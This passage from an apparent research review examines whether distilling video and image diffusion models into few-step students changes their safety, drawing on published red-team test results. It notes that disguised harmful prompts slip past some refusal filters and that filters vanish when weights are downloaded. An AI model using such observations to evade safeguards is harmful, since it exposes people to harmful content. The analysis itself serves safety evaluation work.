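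The same problem affects any comparison between a released few-step model and an unrelated full-step model. The two may differ in training images, filtering, safety tuning and how well they follow prompts. Testing a student against its own teacher removes most of the difference in original training data, since the student usually starts from the teacher's weights. Differences that the developer introduced during or after distillation remain, such as new training images or extra safety tuning. To separate their effects from those of distillation, the developer would have to publish what it did at each stage or release the student as it was before the later tuning.

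A company can block harmful prompts on its own website, but anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without that filter. Friedrich and colleagues therefore regard safety measures taken during training as more durable for open-weight models. For a downloadable student model, the relevant unsafe rate is the one measured without any filter.

### What the developers of students report

People often distil models that others made. In *PDMD*, Wang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, distilled two video models developed by other companies, Wan2.1 and MiniMax-H3. One of their comparison models was a four-step adapter for MiniMax-H3 that a member of the public had posted online. Even if the original developer tests its model thoroughly, it's possible that nobody will repeat those tests on the distilled versions that others make.

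Wang and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they "have not evaluated whether distillation preserves the safety behavior of the base models". They also assert there that a student inherits its teacher's capabilities and biases, but they report no measurements of bias. They promised to release the Wan2.1 student and an adapter for MiniMax-H3, so users would receive models whose safety relative to their teachers is unknown.

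In *DMAD*, Yu and colleagues distilled the same two families of video models, as well as SDXL. They warn that students may inherit inappropriate behaviour from their teachers and from the training data, and recommend safeguards against impersonation, misinformation and non-consensual content. They tested visual quality, audio quality and how well the output matches the prompt, but not how often the output is harmful. Their video students also learned from real videos, so the teacher is not the only possible source of inappropriate behaviour.

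Both papers contain hints that the effect on safety could vary between teachers. In *PDMD*, human raters preferred the four-step student of Wan2.1 to its 50-step teacher for visual quality and motion, but they preferred MiniMax-H3 to its student by 37 percentage points overall. If more realistic output makes harmful requests succeed more often, as Friedrich and colleagues suspect for images, the same method could raise the unsafe rate for one teacher and lower it for another.

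### Safety tests of video models

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven text-to-video models with 780 harmful prompts in 13 categories. Some prompts requested harmful content directly, and others disguised the request as innocent. GPT-4o judged each video from ten frames and agreed with human annotators 86 percent of the time. Four of the models have open weights, and the other three, Luma, Pika and Nova Reel, are available only as services.

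| Model | Direct requests refused | Direct requests that produced harm | Disguised requests refused | Disguised requests that produced harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 0% | 34% | 0% | 14% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0% | 45% | 0% | 26% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 19% |
| Luma | 42% | 19% | 8% | 14% |
| Pika | 5% | 52% | 0% | 28% |
| Nova Reel | 81% | 8% | 46% | 11% |

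The open models never refused a request. Nova Reel had a much lower rate of harmful output, 8 percent, mainly because it refused most direct requests. When it accepted one, the video was harmful about 42 percent of the time, similar to the open models. A student distilled from a model like this learns to imitate the generator, not a filter that blocks prompts before they reach it. If a company released the student's weights, users might get harmful videos about 42 percent of the time instead of 8 percent.

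Disguised requests produced fewer harmful videos than direct ones from every model except Nova Reel, whose rate rose because it refused fewer of the disguised requests. Potter and colleagues attribute the lower rates to limited ability rather than better safety, because the models often failed to understand what the prompt was asking for. Results for accepted requests alone support this explanation. For all seven models, including those with filters, the share of accepted requests that produced harmful videos was between two-fifths and three-fifths as high when the requests were disguised. However, a disguised prompt also has more harmless readings, so a model could follow it correctly and still produce nothing harmful.

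A separate test of how accurately the models depict ordinary scenes gives further but uneven support. VideoCrafter2 had the lowest accuracy (36 percent) and the lowest harmful rate of the four open models. Pika had the second-highest accuracy (63 percent) and the highest harmful rate of all the models. But Vchitect-2.0 and OpenSora 1.2 had the same average harmful rate, even though Vchitect-2.0 was considerably more accurate (49 percent compared with 37).

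A video student that follows prompts poorly could easily look safer than its teacher. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reducing the undistilled Wan2.1 from 50 steps to four cut its score for matching the prompt from 75.2 to 48.3. That four-step model would probably score as safer on a safety test simply because it can no longer show what the user asked for. Four-step students made by six methods scored between 72.9 and 76.6, close to the teacher, so the problem should be smaller for them. A careful comparison would still test both models on harmless prompts of similar difficulty and report how often each fails.

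*VMDT* also covers stereotypes and memorisation. When given prompts about social roles such as occupations, all seven models over-represented White people and younger people, and all except Luma and Pika over-represented men. The imbalance was larger than in image generators. Potter and colleagues tested memorisation with 1,000 captions from a dataset used to train many video models. The models generally reproduced little of the dataset, although VideoCrafter2 sometimes added watermarks from copyrighted training videos.

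Some video models inherited their ability to depict harmful subjects from image generators. Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* that most video models at that time were built on Stable Diffusion. Their developers kept the layers that draw individual frames fixed and trained only new layers for motion. Copying weights in this way can pass harmful content from one model to the next without distillation.

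### What image detectors miss in video

Some harms in a video exist only in the sequence of frames, so an image detector cannot find them. Potter and colleagues included prompts for two such cases. In one, each frame is harmless on its own and the harm appears only when the frames are viewed in order. In the other, rapid flashing could trigger a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. Their method is also limited, because ten frames from a clip of up to ten seconds can show that the brightness changes but not necessarily how quickly.

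This gap matters particularly for students because distillation can change motion considerably. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Wan2.1 scored 68.6 on a measure of how much movement the videos contain, while its four-step students scored between 59.4 and 89.7. A student and its teacher could produce equally violent frames, but only one of their videos might show a blow being struck. MiniMax-H3 and its students also generate sound, so harmless pictures could accompany threats or hateful speech that image detectors would miss.

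Badly made video can cause the opposite error, where a weak model looks unsafe because its mistakes disturb viewers. Pang and colleagues recruited 403 people to label 2,112 videos made from prompts intended to produce unsafe content. The largest category of unsafe video was "distorted or weird", with 590 videos, followed by 445 pornographic and 204 violent or bloody ones. A student model with fewer distortions than its teacher might score better in such a study even if it depicts requested violence more clearly.

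Checking every frame of a finished video also takes a lot of computation. Pang and colleagues instead trained classifiers to examine partly denoised videos and stop generating any that were likely to be unsafe. The classifiers were more than 90 percent accurate on each of three models and cut computing time by up to a factor of ten. A four-step student would benefit less, because stopping it after the first step cuts computing time by at most a factor of four. However, Gandikota and Bau found that few-step image students largely fix the layout in the first step. If video students do the same, an early check might be more reliable for them than for their teachers.
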